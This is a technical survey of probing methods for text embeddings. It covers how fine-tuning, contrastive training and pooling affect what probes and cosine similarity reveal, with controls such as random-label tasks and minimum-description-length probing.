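Researchers often say a vector has "lost" information about a property both when the information is gone, meaning no classifier could recover it, and when it is down-weighted, meaning it is still there but has little effect on cosine similarity.

Suppose the third dimension of a vector encodes tense, with "The dog sleeps" at (2, 2, −1) and "The dog slept" at (2, 2, 1). Their cosine is 0.78. If training shrinks the third dimension to a tenth of its size, the cosine rises to 0.998, and a search engine would treat the sentences as nearly identical. A linear probe that checks the sign of the third entry would still identify the tense correctly. Shrinking a dimension by a factor of 10 reduces its contribution to the dot product by a factor of 100, but a probe can compensate by making one weight 10 times larger.

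Moving all the vectors in the same direction also changes cosines without removing anything. The vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2) have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 0) to both raises it to 0.95. For a probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$, adding a vector $m$ to every embedding gives

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b = w \cdot x + (b + w \cdot m),$$

so a new constant is enough to restore its original predictions.

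If cosine similarity is insensitive to tense, that is therefore no evidence that the vector lacks tense. A falling probing score is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because in practice probes are trained for a limited time, often with a penalty on large weights, and may fail to detect a property whose effect on the vector has become very small.

### What fine-tuning does to probing scores

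Two studies from 2020 already gave reason for caution about claims of forgetting. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on NLI, question answering and grammatical parsing, and found no catastrophic forgetting of linguistic information. Most changes were in the top layers, although parsing changed more of the network.

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues ran sentence-level probes on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing*. Fine-tuning sometimes changed probing accuracy substantially, but the direction and size of the change depended on the model, the fine-tuning task and the probe. It rarely improved a score more than using a better pooling method on the original model did. The study did not train its models for similarity or retrieval.

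Newer evidence shows that a contrastive loss can make grammar much easier to read from embeddings when the pairs depend on grammar. In *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation*, Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual relative of BERT to classify reviews as positive, negative or neutral. In some versions, they added a contrastive loss on individual words. One part of this loss matched words with the same grammatical relation, such as two subjects, and another matched words from reviews with the same sentiment. Some versions also had an attention bias, which gave the pooling step direct access to the grammatical labels during training.

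They then froze each encoder and trained a linear probe to predict the grammatical relation of each word in an English dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which gives 100 times the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on the sentiment task.

| Training | All relations | Subject | Negation | Determiner | Sentiment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 46.2 | 68.5 | 7.9 | 80.4 | 76.5 |
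| With contrastive losses | 91.7 | 92.0 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 76.5 |
| With contrastive losses and attention bias | 90.4 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 80.4 |
| With attention bias | 29.8 | 36.8 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 77.4 |

The contrastive losses nearly doubled the overall probing accuracy, but they used the same kind of labels that the probe had to predict. The result shows that such a loss can organise word vectors by grammatical relation, but not that matching sentences by meaning would do the same. The F1 score for sentiment classification stayed at 76.5, so the change didn't help with that task.

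Imran and Gómez-Rodríguez attribute the lowest score, 29.8, to sentiment training partly erasing the encoder's grammatical information. With the labels available at the pooling step, the encoder had less need to encode them itself. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't probe the encoder before fine-tuning, so the size of any loss is unknown. The experiment also used only one dataset and one random seed.

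The score of 7.9% on negation is strangely low, because a word such as "not" is almost enough to identify it. The probe may not have trained for long enough. The test set has 407 reviews and 3,042 labelled words. If the 1,400 training reviews have a similar number of labelled words per review, 30 passes in batches of 1,024 words amount to only about 300 updates. A probe with so little training could easily miss information that sentiment training had made less prominent.

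### Embeddings made from large language models

LLM2Vec, a recipe that BehnamGhader and colleagues published in 2024, turns a left-to-right language model into an embedding model in three steps:

1. Allow attention to run in both directions.
2. Hide some tokens and train the model to predict each one from the vector at the position before it. This keeps the model's habit of predicting the next token.
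3. Average the token vectors and apply contrastive training, either with SimCSE's dropout copies or with labelled pairs.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, probed models after each stage, using the last-layer vectors of individual words, not sentence vectors. The table gives linear-probe results for a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Llama. The first four rows are accuracies in per cent, and the last two are Spearman correlations with human ratings, times 100.

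| Probing task | Original | After steps 1 and 2 | Then SimCSE | Then labelled pairs instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the subject animate? (from the last word) | 95.9 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 99.4 |
| Is the object animate? (from the first word) | 53.9 | 88.2 | 95.2 | 99.4 |
| Does the verb's event have an endpoint? | 75.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| Is the verb a state or a lasting action? | 90.6 | 86.1 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
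| How concrete is the word? | 75.9 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| How strongly does it relate to the senses and actions? | 58.6 | 46.0 | 60.9 | 56.2 |

The second row shows the expected benefit of two-way attention. In a five-word sentence with the object at the end, the original model's first vector can't contain information about the object, so the probe scores close to chance. After the change, the probe scores 88.2%. But the other five scores fall, including the score for reading the subject from the last word, which was already possible with the original model.

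Contrastive training then restores or improves almost everything, although its loss applies only to the average of the word vectors. The average may be part of the reason. For $n$ tokens with vectors $x_i$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{n} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u},$$

so every token's vector gets the same push. Whatever helps identify the sentence, such as what its subject is, could therefore become readable at every position. This account also fits another of their findings: with labelled pairs, the vectors of words in the same sentence grow more alike in deeper layers.

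The study has several weaknesses as evidence about contrastive training. It lacks a comparison model that continued step 2 for equally long, so some of the recovery may come from extra training. The probes used one random seed, and the two rating tasks had only 87 and 90 test examples. Feng and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in the larger Llama 2, but they compared adapted versions of the chat model with the original non-chat model.

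Their data do support the distinction between cosines and the information a probe can extract. The average cosine between randomly chosen words was highest in the version trained on labelled pairs, whose vectors lay in a narrow cone, and lowest in the SimCSE version. Yet the version trained on labelled pairs has the best probing score in five of the six rows above. Crowded vectors make it harder to compare texts by cosine, but a trained probe can still extract information from them.

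The effects of earlier training can also disappear from similarity scores. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) gave nine language models a short round of extra training on about two million tokens. One version was trained to predict the exact next word, as usual. Another was trained to predict any suitable synonym, so "positioned" would count where the text had "placed". Control versions used random words instead of synonyms, at a low or a full weight. Every version then went through the same SimCSE-style contrastive training.

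These results are for Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters. The similarity score averages nine STS tasks, and the other score averages 15 short-text tasks, such as classification and clustering.

| Earlier training | Similarity, before | Similarity, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 79.6 | 37.3 | 64.4 |
| Exact next word | 44.2 | 80.1 | 37.9 | 64.4 |
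| Synonyms | 48.5 | 79.8 | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Random words, low weight | 42.5 | 79.2 | 37.2 | 63.9 |
| Random words, full weight | 18.9 | 79.9 | 25.5 | 64.7 |

Training on random words more than halved the similarity score, but that version scored as well as the others after contrastive training. Across all nine models, contrastive training shrank the gaps between versions from up to 30.0 points to at most 0.86. With a second training corpus, the gaps shrank from 20.4 points to at most 1.73.

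The simplest explanation is that the random words disturbed the geometry of the vectors much more than the information in the network. The damage was probably shallow, because the earlier training was short and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Much longer training might leave differences that still show after a contrastive stage. The evaluation also has no linguistic probes, so two versions with the same similarity score could still differ in how well they encode tense or word order.

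Models still differ after contrastive training, and their ranking can change. Before training, Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters had the lowest similarity score of the nine original models, at 41.6, and Falcon 3 with 3 billion had the highest, at 53.9. After training, Qwen scored 82.2 and Falcon 77.6. An untuned language model's cosines are evidently a poor predictor of how good an embedding model it can become.

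Some of the useful information is available without further training, but not in the usual vector. During attention, each token contributes a value vector to the mix that other tokens receive. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang and colleagues averaged these value vectors over all tokens and several layers. They tested them by splitting long documents in two and matching each beginning with its ending. In the deeper layers, value vectors did this better than hidden states, the layer outputs that embedding models normally use. Value vectors from Llama 2 also beat all the hidden-state methods that used no special prompt on a set of 14 embedding tasks. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of vector performed about equally well. Contrastive training may therefore work partly by moving information already in the network into the hidden states.

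### When pooling looks like lost grammar

Sentence encoders often do poorly on CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The usual score is Matthews correlation, which is 100 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. Mantri, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Improved Sentence Representations Using Token Graphs* that their pooling method on frozen BERT beat SBERT and SimCSE by 22.5 points on this test. This gap alone doesn't show that similarity training removed grammatical information.

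Their method, GLOT, links tokens whose vectors are similar, mixes the vectors of linked tokens with a small neural network, and takes a weighted sum. These are the CoLA scores for different ways of pooling the same frozen BERT vectors:

| Pooling | CoLA |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 15.8 |
| Mean | 19.6 |
| Marker at the start | 22.7 |
| Learned weights, no links between tokens | 29.2 |
| GLOT | 47.5 |

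GLOT more than doubles the score of mean pooling without changing BERT. It leads the fine-tuned encoders by 22.5 points, so they score about 25, slightly better than frozen BERT with mean pooling. The comparison is therefore no evidence that similarity training made grammar harder to read from a simple pooled vector.

This comparison isn't a fair test of training signals either. Mantri and colleagues trained GLOT's 8.9 million trainable weights on CoLA's own labels, so the pooling step could learn exactly what the test measured. SBERT also used a different pretrained network, MPNet. On the STS benchmark, where similarity training should help, SimCSE scored 3.4 points higher than GLOT.

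A better test would be to train GLOT on the token vectors of both the original BERT and SimCSE. If the scores were equal, SimCSE would still have the grammatical information in its token vectors. If SimCSE scored much lower, that would be evidence of a loss, at least for a pooling method of this size.

### Which words and roles drive similarity?

The cosine between two sentence embeddings seems to depend mostly on which things the sentences mention. In *Representation biases in sentence transformers* (2023), Nikolaev and Padó built artificial sentences with controlled words and grammar. Two sentences had a higher cosine when they shared noun participants than when they shared a verb or a long modifier. Who did what to whom made little difference, so "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" would count as nearly the same.

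The contrastive loss may explain this. If a training batch rarely includes a sentence with the same nouns in different roles, the nouns are enough to find the match, so training does little to make the embedding emphasise the roles. But Nikolaev and Padó measured cosines, so their result shows only how much the roles affect similarity. A probe might still be able to recover the roles, such as who chased whom, from the embedding.

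Attention patterns also suggest a shift towards content words. Roth and colleagues placed each text in a prompt and used the last token's vector as the embedding. After contrastive training, the model's attention moved from the words of the prompt to the meaningful words of the text. (Attention weights are only a rough guide to what a vector contains, because the mixed vectors and later layers matter too.)

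Relying on content words works badly when the same words have different meanings. Hashiloni and colleagues tested 24 embedding models on finding texts with the same meaning as an idiom in context. Even strong models struggled, and relied heavily on shared words and topic. For example, a text that uses "break the ice" figuratively should match one about easing tension, but it shares more words with one about breaking the ice on a frozen lake. This is also a test of ranking, so a model could fail it even if its vectors contain enough information to separate the two uses.

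Different retrieval tasks also seem to emphasise different properties. Fan, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Linguistic Study on Relevance Modeling in Information Retrieval*, fine-tuned BERT to find documents for a search query, answers to a question, or replies in a conversation. They ran 16 probing tasks on each version and compared the scores with the original BERT's. Document retrieval mainly favoured semantic tasks, such as recognising topics, while answer retrieval favoured both syntactic and semantic ones. Reply retrieval did not particularly favour most of the tasks. Recognising synonyms seemed useful for all three, which makes sense because a good match often uses different words.

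The datasets differed in more than the type of retrieval. The document dataset had 250 queries averaging 2.6 words, whereas the conversation dataset had about 590,000 inputs averaging 10.3 words. Comparing each version with the original BERT doesn't remove the effect of these differences. BERT also read the query and the candidate text together, so its vectors could depend on both, unlike an embedding model's.

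## Did the training signal put the property there?

If a probe can recover verb tense from the vectors of an encoder trained on NLI, the vectors contain tense, but this doesn't show that NLI training put it there or that the encoder uses tense to judge entailment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that a network only represents from information that its later computations use. Researchers can test for use by changing the information inside the network and checking whether the output changes. To test whether the training task put the information there, they need to change the training and keep everything else the same.

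In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) changed NLI data so that a property could no longer help with the task, retrained the encoders, and found that probes could detect the property about as well as before.

### Making tense useless for the task

Ravichander and colleagues cut MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs to the 69,652 in which both the premise and the hypothesis have a past-tense main verb. Since the tense is the same in every sentence, it can't help an encoder choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral. They built two more sets in the same way, one with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular objects (43,178 pairs).

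Filtering also shrinks the data, which alone could change the vectors. To control for this, each encoder trained on a filtered set is compared with a second encoder trained on a sample of ordinary MultiNLI pairs of the same size. The property varies only in the ordinary sample.

They tested an encoder that adds up word vectors and a BiLSTM with three kinds of pooling. All started from pretrained GloVe word vectors, which training could adjust. The probe had one hidden layer of 200 units. These are its accuracies, in per cent, for the BiLSTM with max pooling, where guessing scores 50:

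| Starting word vectors | NLI data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Full | 78.34 | 73.96 | 68.53 |
| GloVe | Size-matched sample | 81.14 | 78.56 | 74.79 |
| GloVe | Filtered | 81.04 | 79.51 | 72.44 |
| Random | Full | 62.89 | 69.51 | 62.84 |
| Random | Size-matched sample | 61.05 | 70.32 | 64.68 |
| Random | Filtered | 61.53 | 70.60 | 64.26 |

With GloVe, tense was about as readable after training on the filtered data (81.04) as after training on the size-matched sample (81.14). The size-matched control was essential because a comparison with the full data (78.34) would have suggested that making tense useless made it 2.7 points easier to read.

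All three BiLSTMs scored lower on all three properties with the full data than with the matched samples, by 0.5 to 9.7 points. More NLI training therefore seems to have made tense and number harder to read from the embeddings. The encoder that only adds up word vectors did not show this drop, so the change is probably in the recurrent layers.

The filter's tense labels agreed with SentEval's for only 89% of sentences, so some present-tense main verbs probably got through. Verbs in subordinate clauses could also still vary in tense. Filtering may have a small effect that isn't visible in the max-pooling results alone. Across all four encoders and three properties, it lowered the probing score in ten of twelve comparisons, and the average change was a drop of 0.8 points. Ravichander and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so this could be noise. Even if the effect is real, it is much smaller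 than the 30 points by which the tense score exceeds chance.

### What pretrained word vectors contribute

Models trained on NLI encode tense even if the task doesn't need it, and much of that information comes from the GloVe word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, tense accuracy on the full data fell from 78.34% to 62.89%, a loss of more than half of the accuracy above chance.

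The subject number score fell much less, from 73.96 to 69.51. This may be because the tense probe has to classify new verbs. With GloVe, it can use their similarity to known verbs, but random vectors don't encode that similarity. Subject number, by contrast, often shows in common words such as "are" and "these", which occur in both the training and the test sentences.

GloVe is itself trained on which words occur together, so these probing scores mix the effects of two training signals, as SBERT's do.

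The property's usefulness also made little difference when the word vectors were random. Tense scored 61.53 with the filtered data and 61.05 with the matched sample. A model can score above 50 without having learned tense, because a sentence's words alone reveal a lot about its tense, as SentEval's word-count baseline showed.

### Recovering a letter that means nothing

It is hard to be certain that a property of real sentences is useless for a task, so Ravichander and colleagues also invented a task with a known rule. The premise and hypothesis are strings of letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter, either *a* or *b*. For example, "b" entails "bc" but not "acb". The letter *c* never comes first and has no role in the rule. The probe predicts whether a string contains a *c*.

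They trained a BiLSTM on four versions of the data, each with 20,000 pairs. These are the results with 200 hidden units and last-state pooling:

| Where *c* occurs in the training data | Task accuracy | Accuracy of probe for *c* |
|---|---|---|
| In a random half of all strings | 100 | 90.3 |
| In premises that begin with *a* | 100 | 93.6 |
| In premises and hypotheses that begin with *a* | 100 | 91.1 |
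| In both strings whenever the answer is "entailed" | 100 | 100 |

In the last version, *c* reveals the answer, so encoding it helps with the training task. In the first version, *c* is noise, yet the probe still recovers it 90.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for guessing. Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding, meaning that a vector can encode a property even when doing so doesn't help with the training task.

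Smaller vectors contained less of this incidental information. The researchers varied the encoder's size from 10 to 600 units. Task accuracy stayed about the same, but the probe did worse on the smaller encoders. Making the probe bigger didn't reliably improve its score.

They also tried to remove *c* from the vectors by training a classifier to detect it alongside the encoder and penalizing the encoder when the classifier succeeded. When *c* was noise, this classifier ended up below 50% accuracy at every penalty strength they tried. Yet a newly trained probe then recovered *c* with 94.5% to 100% accuracy, higher than without the penalty. The encoder had apparently learned to make that particular classifier fail without removing *c* from its vectors.

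### Why irrelevant information survives

Even a network with random weights passes on a lot of its input. Take the simplest case, in which the encoder multiplies an input vector $x$ with $d$ entries by a random matrix $R$ with $m$ rows. If the entries of $R$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/m$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Rx - Ry\|^2 = \|x - y\|^2.$$

On average, multiplying by the random matrix preserves the distance between two inputs. With normally distributed entries, the typical relative error in the squared distance is $\sqrt{2/m}$, which is 10% for 200 dimensions and 45% for 10. This fits the finding that smaller vectors contained less irrelevant information, although a BiLSTM is more complicated than one random matrix. If $m$ is at least $d$, a linear probe loses nothing, because there are almost always weights $w'$ with $R^\top w' = w$, and then $w' \cdot Rx = w \cdot x$.

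*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models with random weights. A search for features in their vectors scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the above-chance scores to random projections preserving similarities between input word vectors. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, so training still added a lot.

For one family of networks, there is even a proof that the input stays recoverable in principle. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, consider transformers that read from left to right. They prove that, with probability 1, any two different inputs produce different last-token vectors, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. For two inputs $s$ and $s'$ and weights $\theta$, the proof uses the squared distance

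$$h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2,$$

where $r$ is the last-token vector. This function is smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), so either it is zero for all weights or the weights that make it zero form a set with no volume. One example of weights that separate the inputs excludes the first possibility. A training step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. So *c*, or the tense of a verb, always leaves some trace in such a network. The theorem doesn't promise that the trace is large or that a linear probe can find it.

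Training also has little reason to erase what the starting weights let through. Suppose the sentence vector is $u = q + c\,r$, where $q$ is the useful part, $c$ is 1 if the letter is present and −1 if it isn't, and $r$ is the direction that the random starting weights happened to give it. The output layer computes a single score $z = a \cdot u$. The gradient for the irrelevant direction is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = c\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,a,$$

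so every update moves $r$ along $a$ and leaves the rest of it unchanged. If $a$ is (1, 0) and $r$ starts at (0.6, 0.8), the 0.6 disturbs the score and training pushes it towards zero. The 0.8 has no effect on the score, so the loss contains nothing that would change it, and a probe can still read the letter from the second entry. In a real encoder, $a$ changes during training and all sentences share the same weights, so some of the rest will change too.

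Training a deep network weakens irrelevant features, but only partly. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers to recognise shape, texture or colour. All three features could be read above chance from the upper layers of untrained networks. Training on one feature generally made it easier to read and the others harder, but the others stayed above chance. When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured the one that had been easier to read before training, and the other sometimes became harder to read than in the untrained network. Training can therefore make even a useful property harder to read.

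### Equally readable, but not equally prominent

Probing accuracy doesn't measure how much of a vector's variance a property accounts for. Suppose two independent properties $e$ and $h$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the vector is $(3e, h)$. A probe can read both perfectly, but the first entry has variance 9 and the second has variance 1, so $e$ accounts for 90% of the total.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured this share for properties that a network had to compute. With centred vectors $u(x)$ and a property $f(x)$, it is

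$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W f(x) - u(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u(x)\|^2},$$

where $W$ is the best linear prediction of the vector from the property.

In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs. One copied an input, and the other indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is harder to learn. Both outputs were correct on all test examples, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A property present in 10% of examples also accounted for less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%.

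In transformers that answered questions about English sentences, a noun's identity accounted for more of the variance near the output than its number (singular or plural). Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible answers. The same bias might make words more prominent in DefSent, which chooses among about 30,000 words, than in SBERT, which chooses among three labels, but nobody seems to have tested this. The biases aren't universal. Some image networks gave more variance to shape than to colour, although colour was easier to learn, and one common combination of training settings slightly favoured the hard property in the binary task.

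Variance can show an effect of training that probe accuracy does not. Before training, a linear probe could already read the easy property from the network's last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, so training could barely improve that score. But the property's variance kept growing during training, even after the network had fully learned it.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found the same kind of mismatch in versions of the speech model wav2vec2. One had further training to transcribe speech and another to identify speakers. As well as ordinary probes, the researchers used a reversed probe, which predicts the vector from a list of properties. They left out one property at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became.

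In the top layers of the speaker-identification model, an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds well above the baseline. But leaving speech sounds out of the reversed probe made almost no difference, while leaving out speaker identity made its predictions far worse. In the transcription model, speaker identity remained readable but contributed very little to the reversed probe's predictions. Testing only whether a property is readable would therefore miss most of what the two training signals did.

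The reversed probe has its own bias, because a property described by more numbers can explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues cut their description of words from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution fell to about 57%. Comparing the same property across models is therefore safer than comparing different properties within one model.

### How much do fixed word vectors already contain?

A probe can also recover a property because the words themselves carry information about it. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama 2's vectors, and took their success as evidence that the model represents space and time. To test whether the words alone could explain such results, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors such as GloVe, which are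 the same in every context. For names with several words, he averaged the word vectors.

The data cover 39,585 places and 37,539 people. Predictions are scored by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Static vectors reached 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 on coordinates and 0.78 on year of death. Static vectors therefore support much of the same decoding, but Llama-2-7B clearly does better.

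Most of Llama's advantage came from placing items in the right country or century. No representation ordered places well within countries, though Llama did best. Some of the advantage also came from identifying who or what a name refers to. Barenholtz tested this with static vectors computed from Wikipedia, each representing one particular place or person. On the items that have such a vector, these vectors scored 0.79 on coordinates and 0.80 on year of death, while Llama scored about 0.89 and 0.82.

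This second comparison favours the static vectors, because they are already matched to the right identity and because the lists of places and people also draw on Wikipedia. Barenholtz concludes only that readable coordinates can't establish that a language model has an internal model of the world, since fixed word associations make coordinates readable too, and not that language models lack one. The static-vector results show that a network needn't process a name in context to make the information available. They don't show that the information needs no training, because static vectors are also trained on text.

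*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supports this with a smaller model, Pythia-160m. The model's input word vectors predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 on their own, and an $R^2$ of about 0.38 after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but the gain from training was much smaller than a comparison with an $R^2$ of zero would suggest.

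Barenholtz proposes that researchers report every decoding result next to the result for static vectors on the same items, and describe how large the model's advantage is and what it consists of. Averaged word vectors already serve as this baseline for sentence embeddings.

### What a controlled comparison can still show

An encoder can capture a property incidentally, so a single high probing score doesn't show that the training signal put it there. Incidental encoding is much less of a problem when comparing two training signals. If two encoders have the same architecture and starting weights, they inherit the same incidental information, so a later difference in their scores must come from something that differed during training. Ravichander and colleagues use this reasoning themselves when they compare filtered data with a matched sample.

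The 2018 comparison of translation, reconstruction and parsing comes close to this standard, so the training target is the most likely reason for the encoders' different scores on object number. But these scores don't show that translation requires object number. Testing that would require a translation task in which object number can't help.

When two training signals lead to different probing scores, one may have added information, or the other may have made it harder to read. Comparing both scores with the starting model's can show which happened. For example, DefSent beats SBERT on word content but only matches plain BERT, so definition training seems to have preserved this information rather than added it.

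A comparison that supports a causal claim needs several controls:

- The same starting weights, including word vectors, with several random seeds for each signal.
- The same architecture, vector size and pooling. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge grammatical acceptability. In the upper layers, this raised bigram shift by 5.35 points with first-token pooling but by only 1.74 with mean pooling.
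- The same number of training examples and weight updates, and the same text where the tasks allow it.
- The same probe and probing data, and a score for the model before fine-tuning.
- A version of the training task in which the property is useless, with a size-matched sample of the ordinary task. Ideally the property would vary at random, because a constant property gives the encoder no reason to discard it.
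- A baseline that uses only the input, such as averaged word vectors. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), probes on an untrained encoder could tell whether a number was even. The numbers were in base 8, where the last digit alone gives the answer.
- Many random encoders, if the claim is that training created the property.

One random encoder isn't enough for the last control, because its score may be unusually high or low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing the trained model against $B$ random ones with

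$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1},$$

where $k$ is the number of random models that score at least as high as the trained one. With one random model, $\hat{p}$ can't fall below 0.5. With 100, it can fall to 0.0099. The paper applied this test to mean-pooled BERT vectors and sentiment in film reviews. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly reinitialised versions of BERT. (The probes used only 1,000 sentences, and the later layers did show a growing advantage, so this doesn't establish that pretraining adds nothing.)

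No comparison in the earlier sections has all of these controls, but some of the missing ones would be easy to add. For example, SBERT's gain over BERT on sentiment may come from NLI pairs in which one sentence is positive and the other negative. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of BERT on the NLI data without those pairs and another on a sample of the full data of the same size. If both copies gained equally on sentiment, the opposite-sentiment pairs would not be the cause.

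## How much can a probe's accuracy be trusted?

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the vectors. A strong probe with plenty of labelled examples can score high largely by memorising, while a weak one can miss a property that the vectors encode. Changing the probe or the number of training sentences can also change which of two encoders scores higher. The most useful remedies are to measure how much data, or how large a probe, is needed to reach a given score.

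### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their probes predicted the part of speech of single words, with 45 possible tags, from the vectors of the recurrent language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, every "dog" counted as an adverb. A probe can predict such tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

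$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the second also gets 92.8% of the random tags right. That probe could get most of its 97.3% accuracy on real tags by memorising each word's usual tag. Using a smaller hidden layer or fewer training examples helped, but dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't help reliably.

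Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer was more accurate than its second on real tags (97.2 against 96.6), but the second layer was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer was more accurate because the probe can identify words more easily from it.

Control tasks don't transfer directly to sentence embeddings. Test sentences are new, so a probe can't have memorised random labels for them. The labels have to be assigned by something that recurs, such as a word or a sentence length. SentEval's tense and number tasks use different target words in the training and test sentences, which prevents the most obvious kind of memorising.

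Researchers could test for other shortcuts by adapting a control from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). In that paper, a probe might rely on a state's position in a language model's chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control. For sentence embeddings, researchers could shuffle tree-depth labels among sentences of equal length to see whether a probe uses anything besides length.

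But a high control score isn't always due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe got 74.48% of random part-of-speech tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, although it had appeared to be the most selective probe in other tests. The control task gives each word a fixed random tag, so vectors that make words easy to recognise also make the task easier. Comparing encoders by selectivity might therefore penalise one like DefSent for preserving word information. Selectivity is safer for comparing probes on the same vectors. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) presents it this way, as context for a part-of-speech score.

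### Counting the cost of the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives that label, so a label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit and one with probability 0.95 takes about 0.07.

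The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the probe has a cost too. The online code handles this by sending the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. With $K$ classes, $B$ blocks and $n_1$ labels in the first block, the total is

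$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} -\log_2 q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of sentence $j$, $y_j$ is its label, and $q_{b-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$.

Suppose there are eight sentences to label as past or present, in blocks that end after the second, fourth and eighth. The first two labels take 1 bit each. With encoder A, a probe trained on two sentences gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8, and a probe trained on four gives each of the last four 0.95. The total code length is 2 + 2·0.32 + 4·0.07, or 2.9 bits. With encoder B, the first probe gives only 0.5 and the second 0.8, so the total is 2 + 2·1 + 4·0.32, or 5.3 bits. Without the vectors, the labels would take 8 bits. Given enough sentences, probes on A and B might end up equally accurate, but B's code would still be longer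 because its probe needed more data.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

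At the input layer, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags required a much longer code. Accuracy at that layer was higher for random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while code length was shorter for real tags in all ten. The accuracy ranking of the first and second layers also changed with the random seed, whereas their code lengths stayed well apart.

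A second method, the variational code, directly measures how many bits it takes to describe the probe's weights, and removes hidden units that don't save more bits than they use. At the input layer, the probe kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers for real tags, but 214 and 137 for random ones. The two codes gave similar results, so the same regularity in the vectors seems to let a probe learn from little data and stay small.

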